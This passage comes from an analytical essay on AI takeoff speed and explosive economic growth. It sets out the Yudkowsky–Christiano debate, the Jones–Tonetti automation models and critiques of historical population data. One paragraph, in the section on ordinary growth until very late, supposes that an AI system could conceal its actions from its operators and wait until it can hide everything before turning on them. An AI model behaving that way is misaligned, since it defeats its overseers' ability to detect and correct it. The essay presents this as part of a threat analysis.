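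For Bostrom, a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Progress towards human level can be gradual even if the takeoff is fast. Other writers use the labels differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, could be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

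He considered a slow takeoff the least likely, partly because people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a genius. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are close together, so an AI system might pass from one to the other quickly. He also thought the final software breakthrough might come when computing power was already plentiful. The first human-level system could then expand at once, and it could read far more than any person. Success would also attract money and talent, even before the system contributed much itself.

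Some of these reasons are weaker for today's AI than for the systems Bostrom imagined. Developers already use very large computer clusters to train models on huge collections of text. A model trained on much of the internet before it can do all human work can't get the same boost from that text later. The argument about the narrow human range doesn't depend on a later boost from text or computing power, nor does the argument that AI systems may come to do most of the work of improving themselves.

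### Testing the comparison with apes

Christiano makes the most direct challenge to the comparison with apes in an exchange with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He points out that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not technological ability, and chimpanzees do well enough at both with little technological ability. That ability could therefore jump as a side effect. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and look for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects it to rise much more smoothly.

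Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows something about how minds work. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later build nuclear power plants. The genetic changes were small, so he concludes that there must be at least one modest change in a mind's design that makes many skills possible at once. AI researchers could find such a change too, whatever they were looking for.

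This is good evidence that a jump is possible, but much weaker evidence that researchers would get there without first building something almost as powerful. Christiano thinks that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have started the process. Yudkowsky objects that an earlier system may have most of the technology but hardly any of the effect, just as chimpanzees share most of our brain design but can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

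#### The part played by culture

Culture further complicates the comparison. People had brains as large as ours for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, and a child who grew up without language or teaching wouldn't invent a rocket. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees could come from the ability to pass on knowledge, which a species can gain only once. AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of that benefit.

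Yudkowsky considers this objection. He doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He also thinks people may have gained only a small part of what shared knowledge can offer, because they can't copy complete skills to one another, as AI systems might. But he admits that the first small step in sharing knowledge could matter more than all later improvements. The historical record doesn't show how much of that first gain a new kind of mind could repeat.

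Culture also makes it hard to infer the speed of an AI takeoff from the comparison. Yudkowsky treats the last 10,000 years as an eyeblink in evolutionary time and concludes that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month. Those 10,000 years are 0.2% of the five million years of human evolution, and 0.2% of seventy years of AI research is about seven weeks. Counting from the first modern humans, some 300,000 years ago, gives about four years instead. The result depends almost entirely on the chosen starting point, so it can't be used to determine whether a takeoff would last weeks or years.

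#### Why the other apes could not catch up

Other apes also had no way to copy the advance, because a useful mutation in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees. Countries can copy knowledge from each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of China, which was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at about 3%, because China could easily import existing knowledge. The rise of humans is a good model for a local explosion only if AI projects are more like separate species than trading countries.

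He lists the conditions that would make an explosion local: few leading projects, secret research, designs too different for one project to use another's improvements, and progress so fast that a week's lead becomes decisive. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion mainly because he expected very large returns. But he partly accepted Hanson's view that successful methods would spread and make AI systems more alike. Computer chess had improved faster once programmers shared their code.

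This weakens the argument that one project would leave its rivals behind more than the argument that AI would leave people behind. Even if thousands of AI systems shared every improvement with one another, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. People could be in the chimpanzees' position even if no single AI system was in control.

#### Whether our evolution was a fluke

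Another possible flaw is that we could ask these questions only on a planet where intelligence evolved. Its evolution might have been extraordinarily unlikely, in which case our own history would make it look easier than it was.

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy based on work by Hanson, and by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. In it, many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, although every lock usually takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one is ten times harder than another. Very unlikely steps in evolution should likewise be spread across the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. Such a fluke may have happened earlier, but it is unlikely to have happened in the few million years between apes and humans, because that period is so short.

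### Ordinary growth until very late

Yudkowsky thinks world output could stay near its trend until shortly before an AI system takes over. His reasons concern institutions as much as AI. In his exchange with Christiano, he says that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so doing it in an hour would save little when approval takes far longer. Better house designs don't help much where the law prevents people from building houses. An AI company might have the technology for a fully self-driving car years before regulators let anyone sell one. The most advanced system would probably also be a prototype, with no customers and hardly any effect on GDP.

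An AI system might have its own reasons not to act against its operators yet. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would probably be caught, so it might wait until it could hide everything. A small improvement in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour. Once a system could build its own machinery, regulations and customers' slow adoption would no longer hold it back.

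Christiano expects warning signs much earlier. He imagines people and AI together doubling the speed of AI research at some point, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Each stage makes AI more valuable and attracts more investment. He thinks world output will very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky says such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, though it is possible under his model.

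This makes the sudden view hard to test, since another year of ordinary growth fits the sudden and steady views equally well. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet on the question until the world was ending.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an earlier test of their views and found very little. Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as advances that had surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano replied that he could claim credit only for predictions he had made beforehand. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's then-new programming assistant, might start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a huge leap in two, so neither outcome would give his forecast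 much support.

Yudkowsky was more definite about money. He called Christiano's scenario, in which AI attracts trillions of dollars of investment and probably earns trillions in revenue, "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By the end of the conversation, he allowed that even with a trillion dollars going into AI research, the decisive system could be an odd prototype at the edge of the field, much as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was marginal to spending on transport. An investment boom would therefore be evidence against his view of how the economy absorbs AI, but only weak evidence against his view of how the explosion would start.

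The difficulty remains in his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It treats the outcome of superintelligence as easy to predict but the timing as hard, so there is no date by which the forecast would have failed.

Evidence against this view could still appear before any explosion. Several years of rapidly accelerating growth caused by AI would favour Christiano's account, and so would a long period in which AI systems did much of the research on their successors without any sudden jump. GDP is the weaker test, because growth could stay ordinary for reasons unrelated to an approaching explosion. Progress within AI research is closer to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about, and it should show any change sooner.

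## Steady growth and the limits on acceleration

Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling roughly every 35 years, while machines have taken over one kind of work after another. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that the country adopted electricity, antibiotics, computers, the internet and smartphones during this period, and none of them moved growth away from 2% for long.

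The United States is the usual test case because it has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time, so its growth has depended less on copying other countries' inventions.

This record is evidence against the view that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. World output has doubled roughly three times since 1960, which by Roodman's estimate of B should have tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell.

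Growth may have stayed steady because great inventions kept it from slowing down. In this scenario, which Jones (2026) describes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, AI is the next invention the economy needs to keep growing at 2%. The economist Robert Gordon is more pessimistic. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites his argument that electric lighting and running water changed daily life in ways that few later inventions have matched. Jones, by contrast, calls continued 2% growth the worst case. He expects AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though perhaps not over five, because factories and offices took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers.

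### More research for the same growth

Growth can stay level while research effort soars if each researcher achieves less and less. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over about twenty doublings, each took roughly 15% more research than the one before. The four economists also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and individual firms.

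The decline looks much steeper in the economy as a whole. In the equation that Kremer borrowed from Jones, dA/dt = g · p · A^φ, the growth rate of technology is g · p · A^(φ−1). Research effort p has to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ) to keep that rate constant. A common estimate based on the work of Bloom and his co-authors is φ = −2, so each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research to maintain the same growth rate.

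Growth of 2% has depended on an ever-larger research effort, which people can't keep supplying if the population stops growing. The long period of steady growth is good evidence that returns to research diminish strongly, but it gives no reason to think growth would stay at 2% if the supply of researchers suddenly became much larger or smaller.

### What happens when half the work becomes free

Cheap research may not be enough to speed up growth either, because weak links can hold back the whole process. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The idea goes back to another of Kremer's 1993 papers, named after the rubber O-rings whose failure in the cold was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked.

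Suppose that a restaurant's output depends on cooking, x, and serving, y, and that extra cooking is a poor substitute for missing waiters. A simple formula for this is

output = 1 / (1/x + 1/y)

If x and y are both 1, output is one-half. If machines then make cooking free and unlimited, 1/x falls to zero and output rises to 1. As with arithmetic and negotiation, infinite progress in half the work only doubles total output.

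Hanson used the same kind of formula to combine growth modes. Economists usually describe such formulas by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, infinite progress in a single task makes total output infinite. The restaurant's exponent of −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general version. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, and output of the remaining tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

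(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They use σ = 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute than in the restaurant.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 |

Infinite software would make the country at most about 2% richer. Jones estimates in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that automating half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2.

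These numbers are low partly because they assume that nobody changes jobs. If the restaurant's cooks all became equally good waiters, y would double, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. With σ = 0.3, output would rise to 2.7 times its original level instead of 1.35 times. Some cooks would make poor waiters, and retraining takes time, so the real gain should fall between the two. Jones and Tonetti leave job changes out of the formula but include them in their simulations, where workers move into the tasks that machines can't yet do.

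The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, firms would spend a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest. Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips have tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s. Studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of automating new tasks.

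All of this concerns economic output and is compatible with very fast progress in AI itself, which Jones assumes. He also warns that the harm could arrive before the benefits, because a single broken link can cause a lot of damage.

### The Jones–Tonetti projections

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much past growth came from automation. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it as cheaply as people. Costs are equal at the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve much faster than people do.

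To measure this, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By this count, machines did about 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

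The simulations then add a feedback loop in which automation leads to more automation. Part of output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and run the model with two sets of numbers. The first continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their annual rate of improvement exceeded that of people by at least 9.5 percentage points.

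If AI continues the general pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. Whether machines will eventually do everything hardly affects these figures. If they will, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

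In a simulation that uses the computer industry's numbers, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the American average, so these dates apply to an economy already growing much faster than the real one.

These results are still changing. Jones and Tonetti estimated the gain by 2060 at 19% in their January draft and 13% in their March draft, and slides Jones presented in May put it at 15%. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that the use of ChatGPT was the key weak link in the results. The May slides also include a faster version of the computer case, with growth of 13% by 2040. For the next decade alone, Jones and Tonetti cite other economists' estimates that AI will add between less than 0.1 and about 0.7 percentage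 points a year to TFP growth.

#### How strong the feedback is

The model's long-run behaviour comes down to one number, which measures the strength of the whole loop from ideas to automation to output and back to ideas. If F is that number and n is population growth, and human tasks dwindle without ever quite disappearing, growth settles at

long-run growth = F · n / (1 − F)

This holds only while F is below 1. Above 1, growth explodes.

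For private business, Jones and Tonetti calculate that F is 0.95. With population growing at 1% a year, growth per person eventually reaches 19% a year. So even the simulation that continues historical patterns ends up with growth nearly ten times as fast as today's, though only after an extremely long time.

For the computer industry, F is 2.06. The economy then behaves roughly like the power-law equation with B = F − 1 = 1.06, close to the value in Kremer's model. Starting from growth of 4.2% a year, that equation reaches infinity in 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 because weak links slow growth until machines have taken over almost all of the remaining tasks.

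The value of F depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation in private business were half as high, the authors' rough formula would put F at about 0.57 and long-run growth at only 1.3% a year. Machines would then have been improving at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, rather than at least 3.6. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect slow acceleration while people still do essential work, but we can't use it to predict whether growth will eventually settle at 1% or 19%.

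### Productivity that grows by equal steps

A more pessimistic reading of the record is that growth was never exponential in the first place. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. (This Jones is Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve.)

If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5% growth at first. By 1987 TFP had doubled, so the same step was only 1.25% growth, and by 2007 it was 1%. Equal steps become smaller percentages as the total rises, so on this account the slowdown in productivity growth after the early 1970s, which economists have spent decades trying to explain, needs no further explanation. If the steps stay the same size, TFP growth will be about 0.8% in 2026 and 0.65% in 2060.

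Callum Jones and colleagues tested this on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. They compared an additive model with an exponential one and let the trend in each drift. For each year, they used the data up to that point to estimate the trend and forecast productivity ten years ahead. They then scored each model by how much probability it had assigned to what happened.

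The comparison started with 90% confidence in exponential rather than additive growth. Data up to 1960 couldn't distinguish the two models, so Robert Solow, who studied 1909 to 1949, had no way to tell them apart. Later data favored the additive model, and by 2022 its weight was close to 100%. It also did better in most of the 23 countries studied, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Productivity in Taiwan and South Korea rose in a nearly straight line even during their economic miracles, while China's record was ambiguous.

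Professional forecasters seem to assume implicitly that productivity growth is additive. When Callum Jones and his co-authors converted forecasts from a long-running survey into total factor productivity (TFP), the additive model explained them far better than the exponential one.

Their result also bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. They cite an objection by Alexey Guzey and colleagues that the evidence for this depends on how one measures productivity, since constant percentage growth is a demanding standard if growth was never exponential. The objection is fair about the size of the decline, but if productivity has kept growing by equal amounts while research effort has increased, each researcher still contributes less than before.

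The main limitation is that the steps haven't always been equal. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the estimated yearly step was about 0.02 until the 1930s and then rose to around 0.07 by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this, and the three economists connect such breaks with industrial revolutions. They also say they can't rule out growth that curves upwards more gently than an exponential. Their evidence is strong for the decades between breaks, when a forecaster would do well to assume that productivity growth will slowly decline, but it doesn't help predict whether AI will bring the next break.

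### Why steady growth may not last

Steady growth is easy to observe but hard to explain without special assumptions. Roodman found that his simulated economies almost never settled into steady growth once output fed back into every input. In the formula for long-run growth, if population grows at 1%, growth per person stays at 2% indefinitely only if F is exactly two-thirds, and nothing in the model keeps F at that value. If population stops growing, long-run growth is zero for any F below 1.

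Defenders of the steady view can reply that growth has been steady for 150 years, so a theory that makes this look like a coincidence is incomplete. One possible explanation, which Jones and Tonetti take from earlier work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, is that two forces offset each other. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while making those machines better and cheaper lowers it. The two can balance for a long time, but the balance ends once there are no tasks left to automate.

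#### The last few tasks

Past automation never came close to covering every task, and under weak links nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.3, going from 95% to 99% of tasks automated doubles output, and automating the last 1% removes the limit on output. We therefore can't infer from the modest effect of computers so far whether full automation would cause explosive growth.

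Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the Jones–Tonetti model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is almost entirely about timing. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some jobs, such as caring for confused dementia patients at night or rewiring renovated buildings, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to do all economically necessary jobs better than people by about 2030. Once no essential task needs a person, slow human improvement would no longer limit growth, although energy and other physical constraints still would.

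This reading of the model is correct, but the date is a guess. It assumes that AI's rapid progress at mental tasks will extend to physical ones, and that robots now need ordinary engineering and more training data rather than new ideas. If robots lag by twenty years, physical work limits growth, which is then much closer to the slow projections.

Experts seem to be divided in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economic forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

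#### Numbers taken from the past

Another objection is that the projections assume their conclusion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that nothing in the Jones–Tonetti model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have written down its basic parts ten years ago. Its parameters come from decades in which machines couldn't do research. If AI makes it easier to find and combine earlier work, φ could rise. Coey also expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because doing so is most profitable, whereas in the model new ideas improve all machines by the same general process.

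The model also has no separate category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and ease the shortage of human labour. It does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds itself up before the rest of the economy changes.

Small changes of this kind would be enough to produce an explosion in the model. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 moves F for private business from 0.95 to about 1.02. But the explosion can be far off. Starting from 2% growth, the simple power-law approximation with F = 1.02 reaches infinity in about 2,500 years. Reaching infinity within fifty years would require an F of about 2, roughly double the estimate for private business and close to that for the computer industry.

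Coey's criticisms therefore matter for timing only if AI greatly changes the parameters or directly removes the need for human labour. Data from before 2023 can't rule out either, and both could happen. Coey concedes, though, that proposing changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

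## What the historical data can and cannot decide

Economic growth could have followed a smooth hyperbola, a few separate jumps or a single break around 1800. All three lead to the same modern economy, but they imply different histories before it. On a hyperbola, the growth rate should have been rising between the first farms and 1700. With separate jumps, it should have risen when farming spread and then stayed roughly level until industry. With a single break, it should show no clear trend until shortly before 1800. Choosing between them therefore depends on evidence from the earlier centuries, for which the data are poorest.

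### Where the numbers come from

Most long-run series draw on the same few sources. In 1960 Edward Deevey published rough population totals back to one million BCE. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones covered the period from 10,000 BCE in their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Angus Maddison estimated incomes back to the year 1, and Brad De Long extended them to one million BCE. Kremer took his early population figures from Deevey and most of the later ones from McEvedy and Jones, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Roodman combined data from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison.

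Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compares six population datasets and concludes that very few, if any, are independent. Researchers usually adjust earlier figures, some up to a century old. Roodman finds that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that the totals are accurate, because the estimates draw on one another.

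*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones reached their population estimates. They wrote that they had no basis for calculating north-west Africa's population before the nineteenth century, yet they gave figures for it. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. In their estimates, England's population grows by exactly 750,000 between 1600 and 1650, and by the same amount between 1650 and 1700. Newberry points out that their estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE relied partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

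They also defended their total for the year 1, which is about 100 million below the accepted total for the year 1000, because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. The total therefore partly reflects their expectations, which makes it weaker evidence of what kind of curve population followed.

HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, gives an error range of plus or minus 75% for world population in the year 1. Applied to the usual estimate of 168 million, that is a range of 42 million to 294 million. If we keep the usual estimates of 4 million people for 10,000 BCE and 438 million for 1500, the low, middle and high figures for the year 1 give three very different histories of population growth.

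| People in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 million | 0.024% | 0.156% |
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 294 million | 0.043% | 0.027% |

Growth speeds up more than sixfold well before industrialization if the low figure is right, but slows down if the high one is. The compilers don't say how likely the true number is to fall within their range. The extremes are presumably less likely than the middle, but an error of 50% would remove the acceleration.

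The measured acceleration of growth also depends on which income estimates are used. De Long found that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to estimate ancient incomes from population growth. Roodman objects that the relationship may not hold in a Malthusian economy, because it comes from a period when the world was leaving one. De Long's method has average income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, then barely rising by 1500. Maddison has it falling slightly in the first period and rising by a quarter in the second. With the same population figures, output growth speeds up about 3.4-fold between the two periods using Maddison's incomes, but only 1.6-fold using De Long's.

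De Long also published a version that multiplies output growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for new and better goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800 and nothing before, which makes the industrial revolution look more like a break. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. Newberry still prefers De Long's unadjusted incomes to Maddison's, partly because the Maddison Project's regional figures don't add up cleanly to a world total.

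The figures for the hunting era are even less reliable. Hanson's estimate of how fast hunters multiplied depends on a figure of half a million people in about 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that Weiss's assumptions of 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre actually give 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained an error. If the larger number were right, the population in 750,000 BCE would have been more than twice that in 10,000 BCE. It is more likely that the density is wrong, but either way Hanson's doubling time for hunting isn't a measurement.

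Guinnane's criticism also weakens some of the evidence for the theory behind the hyperbola. McEvedy and Jones often guessed a population from the number of people they thought a given kind of economy could feed. Ashraf and Galor used these figures when they found that, before industrialization, places with better technology had denser populations. The link may be real, but McEvedy and Jones had already built some of it into the data.

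### Garfinkel's test on the years before industry

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. He challenges Kremer's claim that growth was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). As far as he can tell, all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

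He argues that testing the claim on the whole record proves little. Suppose population didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year. Population would be larger in the fast period than in the slow one, so a regression would show the growth rate rising with population, even though the growth rate changed only once. A test that includes the industrial revolution therefore can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from a single jump in the growth rate.

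Garfinkel instead fitted this equation to population data beginning in 10,000 BCE, adding later observations one at a time:

(dP/dt)/P = a · P^b

P is population, and b is the scale exponent that Roodman calls B. When he used only data from before about 1750, his estimate of b was significantly below 1 but not significantly above 0, the value for exponential growth. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

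The result depends on how much weight each observation gets. When Garfinkel weighted observations by the number of years they covered, b was significantly above 0 for most of the period. But this was largely due to one observation, which covered the 5,000 years after 10,000 BCE. When he removed it, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until about the industrial revolution. A plain exponential also fitted better than a hyperbola with b = 1 from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution.

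This is fairly good evidence against strict proportionality, as far as the data can be trusted. It is much weaker evidence against a gentler acceleration, since Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is at the edge of Garfinkel's interval. Guinnane thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted their figures to show constant growth until the late Middle Ages, so a test that finds constant growth in them may just recover that assumption. Garfinkel gives his own regression little weight for a similar reason. He mainly concludes that we know little about growth before industrialization, and that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth.

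### Radiocarbon dates and early farming

Archaeologists can estimate past populations from the charcoal, bones and tools people left behind, rather than relying on guesses. Radiocarbon dating shows roughly how old these remains are. If a region has twice as many dated remains from one century as from another, it may have had about twice as many people in the first. Stephen Shennan's team applied this method to more than 13,500 dates from twelve parts of Europe and found that populations boomed and then collapsed after farming arrived (*From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, Earth Magazine).

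Garfinkel read several such studies, working from their graphs and summary figures without reanalysing the data. Most showed a large burst of population growth within a few thousand years, which the researchers often linked to intensive farming. In many regions, population then levelled off or fell. The growth rate in the millennia with bursts was about the same as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If these estimates are right, growth may not have sped up between early farming and the late Middle Ages.

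*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* reports that populations around the world grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. At that rate, population doubles about every 1,700 years and grows 55-fold in ten thousand years, close to the 42-fold growth that the usual estimates give for the period from 10,000 BCE to the year 1.

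The finding fits a hyperbola poorly, because the growth rate stays level while population multiplies. It also fits poorly with Hanson's jump from hunting to farming, because foragers grew at the same rate as farmers. But growth must have been slower at some earlier time. At 0.04% a year, two people would become 4 million in only about 36,000 years. Newberry cites a genetic study in which farming populations grew five times as fast as much older groups of expanding hunter-gatherers. Both results could be true if growth sped up for foragers and farmers alike around the end of the last ice age.

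In his comments on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population when people are also changing how they live. A village that builds timber houses and stores grain leaves more to find than a camp of the same size. Old remains also decay, so recent centuries can look more crowded than they were. He also suspected that researchers might date "intensive agriculture" by looking for the point where population starts to rise. Garfinkel didn't know whether they did. He thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon dates are nearly useless for this question.

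Garfinkel had also used genetic estimates of ancient population, until a commenter explained that they measure effective population size, which depends on how many people contributed to later generations. If one tribe with better crops wipes out another and then multiplies, the number of people rises, but the effective population can shrink. Garfinkel agreed that the estimates probably couldn't show how total population had grown.

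Even good regional data wouldn't settle whether world economic growth accelerated gradually or in jumps. If farming made growth jump in a dozen regions, each at a different time over several thousand years, growth in their combined output would accelerate gradually. Both views could then be right, one about each region and the other about the world.

### What counts as a good fit

Garfinkel agreed with Roodman that whether B is above 0 matters more than whether it equals 1. He said he had started by testing B = 1 and never fully revised the essay.

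Roodman's other objection was that nobody can say how well a curve fits without a stated model of the errors. Suppose that

y = f(t) + e

Here f(t) is the curve, and e is the error, the data minus the curve. Without any rule for e, every curve fits. Roodman notes that f could even be the skyline of Manhattan, because e would make up the difference. The usual rule is that errors are independent, so one error doesn't help predict the next. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 and population keeps rising, every later error will be positive. That pattern shows that the curve is wrong, even if each error is small.

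Garfinkel also accepted this and gave a standard he hadn't stated before. With perfect data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the errors, he would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth if b were not significantly below 0.5.

Roodman's model partly fails the test he recommends. In his preferred fit, successive errors are too similar to be independent, with a p value of 0.007 (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model is correct). Output rises relative to the model's predictions through the nineteenth century and falls relative to them after 1960. His tests firmly reject constant exponential growth over the whole period, but Garfinkel doesn't defend that view, and a single break in the growth rate would also lead the tests to reject it.

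### Simplicity and prior odds

Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to show acceleration. He thinks this removes one piece of evidence for the hyperbola and leaves us closer to what we believed before looking at the data. His prior belief favours continuous acceleration, because the alternative has more adjustable numbers.

In a simple version of the argument, a bare hyperbola has two parameters besides its starting point, s and B. Three exponentials in a row have five, a growth rate for each era and the dates of the two changes. If each parameter could take ten values, there are 100 possible hyperbolas and 100,000 possible sequences of exponentials. If the two theories start with equal odds, and each theory's half of the probability is divided evenly among its versions, each hyperbola starts out 1,000 times as probable as each sequence. If only one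 version of each theory fits well, the best sequence must then make the data 1,000 times as probable as the best hyperbola does for the two theories to end up equally probable.

This also makes it less significant that Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits better than a hyperbola. The sum has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. Christiano adds that three plain exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data.

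Garfinkel answers that the odds should depend on more than simplicity. Foragers couldn't store much wealth. Farmers got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and almost nobody did organised research. He would be surprised if one equation with constant parameters described all these economies and ours. He also doesn't think a break has to look like one exponential followed by another. A transition that takes several centuries and spreads unevenly between countries would produce a messy acceleration after 1500, like the one in the data.

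He also warns that when a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. He doubts that such curves usually predict well, because in most cases something has changed once and won't keep changing.

Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, unless something made them all change together. If law, energy, education and transport improved independently, their combined effect should be gradual. Garfinkel pointed to the economic historian Robert Allen's account of how one change led to the next. Trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel admits that such accounts are never entirely satisfying, but they answer Christiano's objection by offering a reason for the changes to coincide.

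Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the historical record in years or in doublings of output. If growth rates tend to change after a certain number of years, the period before 1700 should count most. If they change after a certain number of doublings, as Christiano thinks, recent centuries matter much more. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 8 times in the 11,700 years before 1700 and 7.5 times in the 319 years after. Garfinkel's test leaves out almost half of the record measured in doublings, but less than 3% measured in years. The data can't show which measure is right, because that depends on what causes growth to change.

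### The industrial revolution as a test case

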